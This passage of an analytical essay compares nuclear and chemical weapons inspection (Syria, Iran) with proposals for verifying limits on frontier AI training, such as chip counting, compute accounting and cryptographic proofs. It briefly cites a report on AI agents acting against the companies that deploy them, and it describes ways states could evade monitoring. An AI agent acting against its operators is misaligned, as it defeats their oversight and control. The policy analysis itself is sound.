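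A joint UN-OPCW body for identifying attackers blamed the Syrian government for Khan Shaykhun. Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate in late 2017, so it closed. The next year, members of the OPCW, where no country has a veto, voted to let the organisation identify attackers itself. By early 2023 the joint body and the OPCW had together attributed nine chemical attacks to Syrian forces. The OPCW suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, a mild penalty for a government that had gassed its own citizens. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base in 2017, and struck again in 2018 with Britain and France, but neither attack seriously threatened Assad's hold on power.

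Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The OPCW's director general visited Damascus two months later, and the new government promised full access. The OPCW thought there might be more than 100 sites to visit, while Assad had declared fewer than 30. Israeli air strikes had hit some suspected chemical sites in the meantime and may have destroyed evidence. Dozens of undeclared munitions came to light in 2026, confirming what inspectors had suspected for over a decade but could not prove.

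The 2013 agreement still removed most of Assad's chemical weapons. Without it, his army could have used far more sarin, and the Islamic State might have captured some of the stockpile.

### Iran and the 2015 deal

In 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was building an undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions. In July 2015 Iran reached a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Its main terms were:

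- For 15 years, Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and would keep no more than 300 kg of it, in the form of uranium hexafluoride. A bomb normally needs about 90%.
- For ten years, it would enrich with only 5,060 centrifuges, all of an old type.
- It would apply the Additional Protocol, and let the Agency monitor its production of centrifuge parts for 20 years and of uranium ore concentrate for 25.
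- If Iran refused to let inspectors visit a suspicious site, a commission of the parties could order access within 24 days, by a majority that Iran, Russia and China could not block.

American officials estimated that these limits lengthened Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough material for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year. The extra monitoring was cheap. In 2025 the IAEA put its cost, including the Additional Protocol, at €10.4 million a year.

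The Agency reported each quarter that Iran was within the limits, apart from two small excesses of heavy water in 2016. President Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and brought back American sanctions. He objected that the limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles. Iran kept to the limits for about another year while it waited for European governments to make up for the lost trade, but they could not.

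Iran began breaking the limits one at a time in July 2019. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and began enriching to 60% that April. The Agency could report most of this promptly because its inspectors still visited the enrichment plants. They had less success resolving an older question about uranium traces at places Iran had never declared. The traces may have been left over from a weapons programme that Western governments believe ended in 2003.

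On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's failure to cooperate on those traces put it in breach of its safeguards agreement. Iran announced a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June.

### From the strikes to the Security Council

By the end of June 2025 the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors from Iran, and in July Iran suspended cooperation by law. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections. But Britain, France and Germany had already begun restoring UN sanctions through a procedure in the 2015 deal that other countries could not veto. The sanctions returned on 28 September, and Iran said it would suspend the Cairo agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA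 Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. Inspectors still got into many of the undamaged facilities that autumn, as the IAEA told its Board. After the Board passed another critical resolution in November, Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and inspections stopped completely. A memorandum in June on ending the war raised hopes that inspectors would return. Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that Rafael Grossi, the Agency's director general, expected the inspections to go ahead, but inspectors visited only the Bushehr power station.

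The Board reported the breach to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3. The Agency's statute required that step, but the Board had put it off for more than a year. Britain, France, Germany and the United States said in a joint statement that the Board had wanted to give Iran more time to cooperate (UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026). Russia and China voted against, and either can veto any new penalty. For that reason, the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes Council action as unlikely. Two weeks after the vote, Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said Iran would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

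### What inspectors can still account for

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report to the Board, gives the most detailed public account of what the Agency knows. According to news reports, the November follow-up describes much the same position.

| Item | Last reliable information | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% | Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg by June 2025 | Amount and location unknown |
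| About 8,600 kg of uranium hexafluoride at lower enrichments | Estimate for 13 June 2025 | Amount and location unknown |
| Centrifuges and the workshops that make them | Access to workshops ended in February 2021 | Number unknown |
| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | Iran declared it in June 2025 | Never inspected, exact location unknown |
| Bushehr power station | Inspection in September 2026 | Still under inspection |
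| Other undamaged facilities | Visits to many of them in late 2025 | No access since February 2026 |

The stock in the first row matters most. It contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for about ten bombs at the Agency's figure of 25 kg each. Well over nine-tenths of the work of enriching it to weapons grade is already done. The Agency's guidelines call for monthly checks of such material, but nobody has checked this stock for almost 18 months.

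Iran stored much of it in tunnels at Isfahan. Satellite images from early 2026 showed vehicles regularly coming and going around the entrance, but not what they carried. The stock may still be there, or Iran may have moved some of it. Even if inspectors returned now, they might struggle to account for all of it, because it is hard to tell whether missing uranium is buried under a collapsed building or has been taken away.

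The missing centrifuge records make this worse. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but Iran would need only a small hidden plant to finish enriching this stock. The Agency has been unable to count new centrifuges since 2021, so it does not know how many survived outside the bombed plants.

Iran gives several reasons for refusing access. In November it told the Agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). It also promised to resume full inspections once conditions allowed. On 29 November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, ruled out inspections of sites under threat or attack as long as the Agency refused to condemn the strikes (Press TV, *Iran’s nuclear chief*, 2026). Western governments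 reply that no technical obstacle prevents a visit. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, quotes them accusing Iran of "stonewalling".

Both could be right. A truthful declaration of where the uranium is would give Israel and the United States a list of targets. But a government that had decided to build a bomb would also refuse access, and would give the same reasons. Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) points out that losing the inspectors also leaves each government to rely on its own intelligence, so negotiators no longer start from an agreed set of facts.

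### Did inspections help the attackers?

Iranian officials have accused the Agency of helping Israel and the United States since the first strikes. Eslami made his most specific claim in November 2025, when he said that the first site hit was a plant that made fuel plates for a research reactor in Tehran, and that "information about this location was held only by the IAEA", according to Iran International's *Iran says strikes on nuclear sites undermined UN watchdog’s credibility*. Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026) reported that a year later he accused Grossi personally of passing information to Iran's enemies.

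Grossi calls the accusations lies. According to The Jerusalem Post, he argues that the sites and much of what happened inside them were publicly well known.

Iran has published no convincing evidence that the Agency gave anyone targeting data. Eslami's example is weak, because for years before the strikes the Agency had named the fuel plate plant and its location, Isfahan, in public reports. Israel also had excellent sources of its own. Its agents stole a large part of Iran's nuclear archive from a Tehran warehouse in 2018, and in June 2025 it killed nuclear scientists in their homes, which inspectors do not visit.

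Iran says that the new plant at Isfahan was attacked, yet the Agency has never known exactly where the plant is. If Iran is telling the truth, the attackers either found it without the Agency's help or hit it by accident while bombing the tunnels.

A narrower version of Iran's complaint is harder to dismiss, because an attacker could learn from the Agency's reports which plants mattered most and whether a strike was becoming urgent. The Agency reports the size of Iran's stocks to its Board, where the United States has a seat, and journalists usually get the reports within hours. Iranian officials also complain that the Agency's critical report of May 2025 gave Israel a pretext to attack. The Agency could hardly have avoided this, because its job is to tell members when it cannot account for something.

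The general fear is not unreasonable either. American intelligence did use the inspections in Iraq in the 1990s for its own purposes. The Agency's confidentiality has also failed. Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025) quotes an Agency report that cites "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and studied the Agency's sensitive documents. If Iran could get them, others might be able to as well.

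### What other governments might conclude

A government comparing these cases could conclude that it would be safer with a bomb than with inspectors. Nobody has attacked North Korea since it expelled its inspectors and built a bomb. Iran's enemies bombed it in two successive years, although it had no bomb and had mostly kept its inspectors. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korean officials have cited Libya as a reason to keep their weapons.

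The lesson is less clear than it looks, because North Korea and Iran differed in ways that inspection did not cause. North Korea was already hard to attack in 1994 because it could shell Seoul from across the border. Iran was fighting Israel, both directly and through allied militias, and had enriched uranium to a level for which it had no convincing civilian need. Most inspected states also never face this choice. Japan has far more plutonium than North Korea, but nobody threatens to bomb it, partly because inspectors can account for the plutonium and partly because Japan has a powerful ally.

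The years from 2016 to 2018 are probably more discouraging for a government in Iran's position. Iran was meeting its obligations, as the Agency kept confirming, but after an American election it lost much of what it had been promised. Inspectors had no way to make the United States keep the deal. A state that expects this to happen again would want its rewards early, or would hold on to something it could restart.

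Syria's experience suggests a different lesson for a government that intends to cheat, because partial compliance worked fairly well for Assad for 11 years. He admitted inspectors, gave up most of his chemical weapons, avoided an American attack and kept enough of the weapons to go on using them.

These governments also learned that they could use access to bargain. North Korea announced its withdrawal after the Agency demanded a special inspection, and Iran ended the Cairo agreement after a critical vote. The Agency needs the cooperation of the state it is accusing, so each accusation may reduce the access it needs to prove it. This may help explain the Board's long delay in reporting Iran, though the delay didn't bring the inspectors back.

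Leaving the treaty is the most extreme way of shutting inspectors out. Any member can withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. The Security Council declared in 2009 that a state remains responsible for breaches it committed before leaving, but the Council would still have to agree on a penalty. Iranian politicians have often threatened to withdraw, though President Pezeshkian said in September 2025 that Iran would stay.

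### Do violators win?

Trachtenberg (2025), a former senior official in the US defence department, argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that we should expect cases like these. His argument is about Russia and China. The United States wants stability, he says, while its rivals want to overturn the existing order, so a treaty cannot serve both. In his account, the United States keeps its promises and delays modernising its weapons, while its rivals cheat and the American government is slow to call out their violations. He thinks self-deception has driven American arms control policy. His examples are the Soviet Union's largest build-up of missiles that could destroy American ones, which followed the 1972 treaty on missile defences, and Russia's later violations of the INF Treaty.

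The INF case supports Trachtenberg's point about delay. The United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile in 2014, years after the tests had begun, and did not leave the treaty until 2019. By then Russia had deployed the missile and the United States had nothing comparable. The three cases above, which he does not discuss, offer more support. North Korea received oil while it looked for centrifuges, and Syria escaped punishment for Ghouta.

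His argument has weaknesses, though. The Soviet build-up came after the 1972 treaty, but that doesn't show the treaty caused it, and nobody knows how many missiles the Soviet Union would have built if it had also needed to overwhelm American defences. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States did. Democracies don't always keep agreements either, as when the United States left the 2015 deal while Iran was complying with it. Trachtenberg could rightly answer that leaving openly is different from cheating in secret, but the result may look much the same to the other party.

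Defenders of inspection usually reply that detection worked and enforcement failed. The American strategist Fred Iklé warned in 1961 that catching a violator achieves little unless governments are ready to act on it. The North Korean samples provided warning 14 years before the country's first nuclear test. In Iran, the Agency reported the growing stock of uranium enriched to 60% every few months. But the great powers did not agree on how to respond. China and Russia shielded the accused states, and the United States changed its policy from one president to the next.

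That reply is right about plutonium at Yongbyon and enrichment at Natanz, but it overstates what inspectors achieved elsewhere. Outsiders first saw North Korea's enrichment plant in 2010, when the government chose to show it to a visiting American scientist. Syria hid munitions until its government fell. Inspectors were good at monitoring sites they could visit repeatedly but much worse at finding new ones, as the Agency had already learned in Iraq.

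Better enforcement would also need a way around the veto in the UN Security Council. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal provided one by making UN sanctions return automatically unless the Council voted otherwise, and in 2025 the procedure worked as intended. But Iran was already under heavy American sanctions and had just been bombed, so it had little left to lose. It responded by suspending the agreement that would have let inspectors return.

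## Could advanced AI be inspected without exposing other secrets?

Vaynman and Volpe doubt that any treaty could control military AI. From outside, a military AI system may look the same as a commercial one, because the difference lies in the code. Inspectors would therefore have to examine how the system works. Armed forces and businesses are adopting AI for so many purposes that this access could expose other weapons and products, and Vaynman and Volpe expect states to refuse it. They suggest that states instead agree on how they may use AI and watch for the effects, although other states could then respond to a violation only after it had done damage.

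Their forecast is about military uses. Many proposals avoid having to tell military from civilian AI by applying one rule to every large training run, whoever carries it out. Inspectors would need to check how large a run was, and perhaps whether the developer had tested the model for dangerous abilities, but they would not need to know what the model was for.

### Counting chips

A large training run is hard to hide because it needs scarce chips, a lot of electricity and a building to put them in. The time it takes is:

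time = operations ÷ (chips × speed × utilisation)

- Operations: the number of calculations in the whole run
- Speed: how many calculations one chip can do per second
- Utilisation: the share of that speed the chips reach in practice, since they spend much of their time waiting for data

California's 2025 law on frontier AI starts to apply at training runs of 10^26 operations. If each chip can do 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, and reaches 40% of that in practice, a run of that size would take about 29 days on 100,000 chips or 290 days on 10,000. Including cooling, the larger cluster would need roughly 150 megawatts, as much as a small city.

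*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that compute is easier to control than data or algorithms, the other two things a developer needs, because it is physical. Specialised chips also outperform ordinary ones by so much that a developer can't easily do without them. In these respects, frontier training resembles the nuclear industry, with its limited number of large, specialised sites, more than AI as a whole does.

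But inspection could still expose other secrets, which is the other half of Vaynman and Volpe's problem. Daley points out that one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A monitor checking the size of a training run might ask how many chips the cluster has, how they are connected and how busy they have been. The answers could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do secret work.

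### What a chip count can miss

A limit on compute is useful only while compute is a good guide to what a model can do. Better training methods make it a less reliable guide, because developers can reach the same ability with less compute. The table is based on the assumption that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year.

| Chips | Training time at the start | After one year | After two years |
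|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 10 days | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 96 days | 32 days |
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 2.6 years | 11 months |

After two years, 10,000 chips could do in about a month what took 100,000 chips a month at the start. The run would also need only about 10^25 operations, far below the original limit.

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, estimates in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. The extra progress must then come mostly from getting more out of each operation, so a compute limit would go out of date at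 least twice as fast as the earlier trend suggested. The speed-up may be smaller elsewhere, since METR's estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers.

Developers can also add abilities after training. Daley gives the example of reasoning models, which can do new things when they use more computing time on each question. A limit on training operations would not cover this, so monitors would have to watch how companies run their models as well as how they train them.

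Copying is a bigger problem. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who gets the file can run the model without training it. Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model that anyone can download, has 400 billion weights. At one byte each, they fit on a portable drive. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests that ran Maverick on eight H100 chips. Inspectors looking for clusters of thousands of chips would not notice eight. As Daley says, a monitoring system that discovers a forbidden run after the model has been trained and copied provides information but not a warning. However, running millions of copies at once takes a lot of chips, so a state that wanted to use a copied model across its economy or army would still need large data centres.

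Faster and cheaper chips shorten training time, as better methods do. Nvidia's B200, which followed the H100, is more than twice as fast, so a treaty that counted chips without allowing for their speed would soon be too lenient. Developers may also learn to spread one run across many smaller sites. Harack and colleagues assume that they will, with little loss of efficiency, and that training methods will improve quickly, so their proposals cover small data centres as well as large ones.

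Governments could respond by lowering the limit every year or two. But each reduction would subject more sites to inspection, including more ordinary businesses and more military computers, and inspectors would see more that had nothing to do with frontier AI. Training may resemble nuclear technology now but move towards Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone over time. Daley treats training compute as a useful warning sign for the near term, not a permanent measure of what AI can do.

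### What inspectors could check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the job into four questions:

- Did the developer produce its declared models in the way it said?
- Do those models have the required properties, such as a passing result on a safety test?
- Does the declared work account for everything that known data centres did?
- Is anyone hiding data centres, or large scattered collections of chips?

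The paper considers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, so inspections would not affect most companies and universities. It also points out that a state could pass every check even if the rule being checked did little to reduce the danger.

**Chips and buildings.** Inspectors could start by picking chips at random from the state's list and checking that they are there. If 5% of the listed chips were missing, a sample of 45 would have a 90% chance of including a missing one. If only 1% were missing, inspectors would need to sample about 230 for the same chance. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, 1% is 1,000 chips, which would take almost eight years to complete a run of 10^26 operations. Inspectors can therefore tolerate larger gaps than they could in a plutonium store, at least until better methods make 1,000 chips more useful.

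Inspectors need no new technology to visit a site, and giving them generous access could often make up for missing tools. But they would learn little about what a rack of chips is computing by looking at it.

Inspectors need records to learn what the chips did. Chips could keep their own logs. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of ways to verify AI agreements describes attaching a second, simpler computer to each chip to monitor it. The simpler computer would also need protection against tampering, but it might be easier to build than an advanced AI chip. Inspectors could also install devices that copy the data passing between chips, or sensors that measure the chips' power use.

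Inspectors could use these records to account for computing much as they account for plutonium at a reprocessing plant. They would add up the declared work and see how much computing was left over. In the example above, 100,000 chips could do about 1.3 × 10^27 operations in a year, enough for nearly 13 runs of 10^26. If the error in the yearly total were 5% (an invented figure), inspectors could reliably detect a gap only if it reached about 2 × 10^26 operations, or two complete runs. To catch a single run reliably, the error would have to be below about 2.4%.

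As at a reprocessing plant, shorter accounting periods would help more against a full-speed run, which would occupy the whole data centre for a month, than against one spread thinly over the year. Baker and colleagues' list of unsolved problems includes a related one, estimating how efficiently a given cluster should run a given job and how much power that should take.

**Repeating samples of the work.** A developer could save its model at regular intervals during training. Inspectors would pick intervals at random, repeat the calculations on computers they trust, and check that the result matches the next saved version. If a run had 1,000 intervals and the developer had misreported 50 of them, repeating about 45 would give a 90% chance of finding at least one, using less than 5% of the original run's computation.

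The same calculation can give slightly different answers on different chips, so inspectors would need to know how large a difference the chips alone could cause. They would also need ways to detect whether someone had doctored the declared code or data to pass the check. Even a perfect match shows only that the declared work took place, so inspectors would also need the accounts to check that the data centre did nothing else.

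Cryptographers can prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In November 2026, Anthropic and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare released FlashProve, which can prove that a particular model produced a particular reply. A company first publishes a file that commits it to one set of weights without disclosing them. It can then attach a proof to each reply, which anyone can check against the file. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development.

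FlashProve works, but it takes too much computing for a busy service to prove every reply. According to Pogorelec, checking the proof for a reply of about a thousand tokens (word fragments) takes 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. Producing the proof takes about 72 times as much chip time as producing the reply, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Proving one reply in a thousand would add only about 7% to the service's computing, and could still deter cheating if the company could not predict which replies inspectors would choose.

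FlashProve's developers used software to check the mathematics, but someone still has to confirm by hand that the program matches it. FlashProve also covers only running a model, not training it, so it can't show how many operations were used in training or what else was running in the same building. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong writes that modern cryptography can already prove that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. That is true for some narrow claims, but not yet for the claims about training that a compute treaty would depend on.

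### What exists and what does not

Baker and colleagues arrange possible checks in six layers. Three use technology: security features inside chips, devices that tap the network between chips, and external sensors combined with repeated samples. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The layers are meant to be largely independent, so that a state would have to defeat several at once to cheat.

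If each of three independent layers had a 50% chance of catching a violation, together they would have an 88% chance. But the layers may share weaknesses. For example, a compromised supplier could affect both the chips and the sensors. A government that frightened its scientists into silence would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews.

| Tool | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and first hints of cheating | In use, but hard for third parties to verify |
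| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Violations that staff know about | Could start with little preparation, reliability unclear |
| Site visits and chip counts | Number of chips and size of the site | Need consent but no new technology |
| Security features in chips | What each chip ran | Some versions are common, but states could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Whether traffic between chips fits the declared work | Devices and methods of analysis need development |
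| Sensors and repeated samples | Whether declared work is real and accounts for all computing | Unsolved technical problems |
| Proofs about individual replies | Which model produced a reply | Prototype |
| Jointly verified data centre | Results of confidential tests | Proposal |

Harack and colleagues propose that narrow-purpose devices in each country's data centres would record what the chips did. A separate, jointly verified data centre, whose machines and software both sides had examined, would carry out confidential checks. Neither government would have to give its models or data to the other.

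Harack and colleagues conclude that no one could verify rules for data-centre computing today, but that five years of serious effort would probably make it possible. They think states could already verify some easier agreements, such as one to pool resources for a shared project. Detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would remain difficult to verify even after five years, because inspectors would have to look inside the weapons, which fits Vaynman and Volpe's forecast.

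Five years is a long time if AI progress has doubled in speed, and the estimate depends on an effort that governments may not make. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but nobody has built many of these tools or tested them against attack, so designs that look sound on paper could still fail against a national intelligence agency. I trust the five-year estimate more for checking declared work than for ruling out hidden work, because nuclear inspectors have struggled for decades to rule out secret plants.

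The choice of tools also depends on who makes them. Chinese and American officials have little reason to trust logs from chips designed by the other country's companies. Devices outside the chip avoid part of this problem, because both governments could examine them before installation. Some proposed chips could block forbidden work as well as report it. A government might accept monitoring but refuse to let a rival control its computers, so Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action.

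*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers published by the Safe AI Forum in November, groups the options differently. It distinguishes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Visits and interviews fit most naturally under oversight, FlashProve under proof, and monitored chips under infrastructure. The researchers describe the three as complementary and say that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. Part of the paper's value may be its joint authorship, because an American proposal for inspecting Chinese data centres would attract suspicion however good the engineering was.

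### When better monitoring makes a deal harder

Daley argues that better monitoring technology could worsen the transparency–security trade-off rather than ease it, because improvements in AI help a rival find secrets as well as violations. For example, a series of totals for chip use might reveal how often a laboratory starts new experiments. An analyst could combine these totals with satellite images, hiring records and power use to estimate when the laboratory's next model will be ready. The rival could also keep the data and analyse it again years later with a more capable AI.

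He describes a loop:

1. A government worries about what its rival could infer, so it releases less data.
2. With less data, the rival is less sure that the government is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof.
4. Meeting the higher standard requires more access, which makes the government worry more.

Better analysis narrows the room for agreement if it exposes other secrets faster than it improves the detection of cheating. Suppose each unit of access adds 6 percentage points to a rival's chance of detecting a violation, and a government can safely allow ten units. The rival then has a 60% chance of detection. Better analysis might raise the gain to 9 points per unit but double the secrets that each unit reveals. The government would then allow only five units, and the chance of detection would fall to 45%. If each unit revealed only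 a quarter more secrets, the government could allow eight units, and the chance would rise to 72%.

These numbers are invented, and Daley offers an argument without measurements. The satellites that helped with SALT I and the scanner at the Soviet missile factory are examples on the other side. But inspectors used the scanner to answer one question about one object. Computing records contain much more information, so it is harder to know what a clever analyst might learn from them.

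His main remedy, which he calls filterability, is to design monitoring systems that separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state check what was collected, kept and passed on. Engineers would test how much other information leaked when someone asked the system many questions or combined its answers with other data. Chemical inspectors already filter their sample results in a similar way. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* similarly proposes that the parties agree on a narrow set of claims to check and keep weights, training data and customer data private.

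Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but he says nobody has shown that filtering works across a whole monitoring system against a hostile state. Filters also can't stop an intelligence agency from drawing conclusions from other sources.

He proposes testing doubts about the sensors as well as the sensors themselves. Experts would agree in advance which kinds of cheating to consider, disclose who was paying them, and have others repeat their results. A panel trusted by both governments could handle the most sensitive tests and publish only its conclusions. This would make it harder for opponents to raise a new technical objection whenever a deal came close, though it would do little to persuade those who distrust the panel.

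Joint tests could start before any treaty, as they did for seismology. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. The seismologists took two decades, but Daley thinks AI would need short cycles of testing that governments could revise as the technology changed. He expects all of this only to slow the loop.

### An assessment with most of the evidence removed

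METR's assessment of Anthropic is a small example of this trade-off. According to Bot Mutiny, the work took eleven weeks between August and October 2026 and required the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on training compute, staff numbers, test scores and the company's own use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

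METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that the pace had doubled, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still argue there was none. So outsiders seem to have learned something from the visit that would have been hard to learn from a distance.

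But Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material included estimates of how fast training methods were improving and details of what might slow progress. Anthropic explained that this information could help other AI developers move faster.

That explanation is plausible, and it is why AI is awkward to inspect. A regulator can use an estimate of how quickly training methods are improving to judge how close a company may be to a dangerous threshold. Competitors can learn from the same estimate what is possible and perhaps where to look, so no one could redact the secret without also removing the evidence.

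METR did keep some independence, since it could say when redactions affected its findings and it published its main conclusions freely. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

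Redactions also mattered less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which was about a different issue, the danger of AI agents acting against the interests of the companies that use them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI helped with the report and, apart from exceptions noted in it, removed nothing important to its conclusions. Perhaps companies can be more open about whether their agents are under control than about the methods behind their progress.

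METR had planned to use the Anthropic visit to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, a question especially relevant to a compute treaty. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR had no right to insist on it. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

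An international inspectorate would have stronger legal rights than METR but a much harder job. Anthropic invited METR, nobody suspected the company of breaking a treaty, and no rival government was watching METR's work. Encouragingly, Anthropic did show METR its secrets and objected only to publishing them. That suggests a body could examine sensitive evidence and report little more than its conclusion, as Coe and Vaynman's neutral inspectorate would. The American and Chinese governments would each have to trust the inspectorate's judgement, as readers of METR's report have to trust METR's, but with far more at stake.

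### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Nuclear inspection is a useful model for deciding who should count what, and how often, but less useful for judging whether the counting would be enough. Physics sets the amount of plutonium a bomb needs, so 8 kg will be as significant in 2040 as it is now, whereas the amount of compute needed to train a dangerous AI model falls whenever someone finds a better training method.

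Evidence of nuclear work also lasts longer than evidence of computation. Inspectors who arrive a year late can still weigh plutonium, and traces in dust or waste may reveal what a plant did earlier. Chips keep no such trace of past calculations unless somebody recorded them. If inspectors lost access to data centres for several months, they might never find out what had happened there during that time.

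An AI model is easy to copy, like a strain of bacteria and unlike a lump of metal. AI companies therefore have the same reason as biotechnology companies to be cautious about inspectors, since handing over a model's weights means handing over the product.

AI inspectors would have an advantage that nuclear inspectors have never had. Harack and colleagues observe that cryptography already lets strangers verify each other's claims across the internet billions of times a day. Nothing comparable exists for checking a tank of dissolved reactor fuel. If researchers can extend proofs that need little computation from single replies to whole training runs, inspectors might be able to confirm that a run stayed within the limit without learning anything else about it.

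Even if cryptography protected every secret, the two sides would still need a reason to want limits. Daley borrows the methods of nuclear arms control but doubts that its strategic logic applies to AI. Some nuclear agreements depended on rough equality, since each superpower could destroy the other and neither expected that to change. A government that believes a lead in AI could become permanent has less reason to accept such a balance.

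## Can monitoring work when states follow different sets of rules?

Most proposals for inspecting AI assume one agreement and one team of inspectors, but the bodies that exist in December 2026 have different members and rules. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* argues that such fragmentation is now normal, because the European Union, China, American states and dozens of other governments are writing incompatible rules. The article is mainly about how organisations use AI, for example in lending or medicine. A bank can follow one set of rules in Germany and another in Texas without much harm. Differences matter more for frontier AI, because people everywhere can end up using a model trained in the country with the weakest rules.

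### What fragmentation does to monitoring

Monitoring has gaps when states do not all belong to the same arrangements. From the 1980s until 2003, the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan and his partners sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. They ordered thousands of parts from a factory in Malaysia. Malaysia accepted IAEA inspection of its nuclear material but did not belong to the group of countries that restricted exports of centrifuge parts. Inspectors had no reason to visit the factory, since it handled no nuclear material. Western intelligence agencies traced one shipment, and in October 2003 the German and Italian authorities diverted the ship taking it to Libya.

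Buyers can also look for the weakest terms. In 1975 Brazil wanted enrichment and reprocessing plants as well as reactors. The United States would not sell them, so Brazil made a deal with West Germany. An AI company could similarly train its models in a country that does not inspect data centres.

When a state belongs to more than one inspection system, inspectors may do the same work twice. Euratom and the IAEA sent inspectors to the same European plants for well over a decade before they agreed in 1992 to share equipment and stop sending two people to do one job. An AI company might have to show the same model to several national institutes, and each extra team would add to the risk of a leak.

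Separate inspectorates can also miss a violation that a single inspectorate would notice. Suppose three countries each require companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, and each country inspects only its own data centres. If a company splits a run of 2.4 × 10^26 operations equally among the three, each inspectorate sees only 0.8 × 10^26, which is below the threshold. They would have to compare records to discover the whole run.

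Fragmentation has advantages too. Small groups of states usually agree sooner, partly because they can leave out states that would object. Argentina and Brazil created their joint inspectorate eight months after agreeing on a common system of accounting for nuclear material, while the Chemical Weapons Convention took about two decades to negotiate.

Separate bodies can also take over each other's work. In Syria, the OPCW took over the job of identifying attackers after Russia's veto closed the joint body that had been doing it. The OPCW could do this because both bodies dealt with the same attacks. If bodies divide the sites between them, none can easily replace another.

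### How the nuclear patchwork held together

Nuclear control has always involved more than one system. The IAEA works alongside Euratom in Europe and ABACC in Argentina and Brazil. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea have nuclear weapons but are outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though North Korea's withdrawal remains in dispute. The treaty requires its members to sell nuclear equipment only under inspection but does not list the equipment, so in 1971 some of the main exporters formed the Zangger Committee to write a list.

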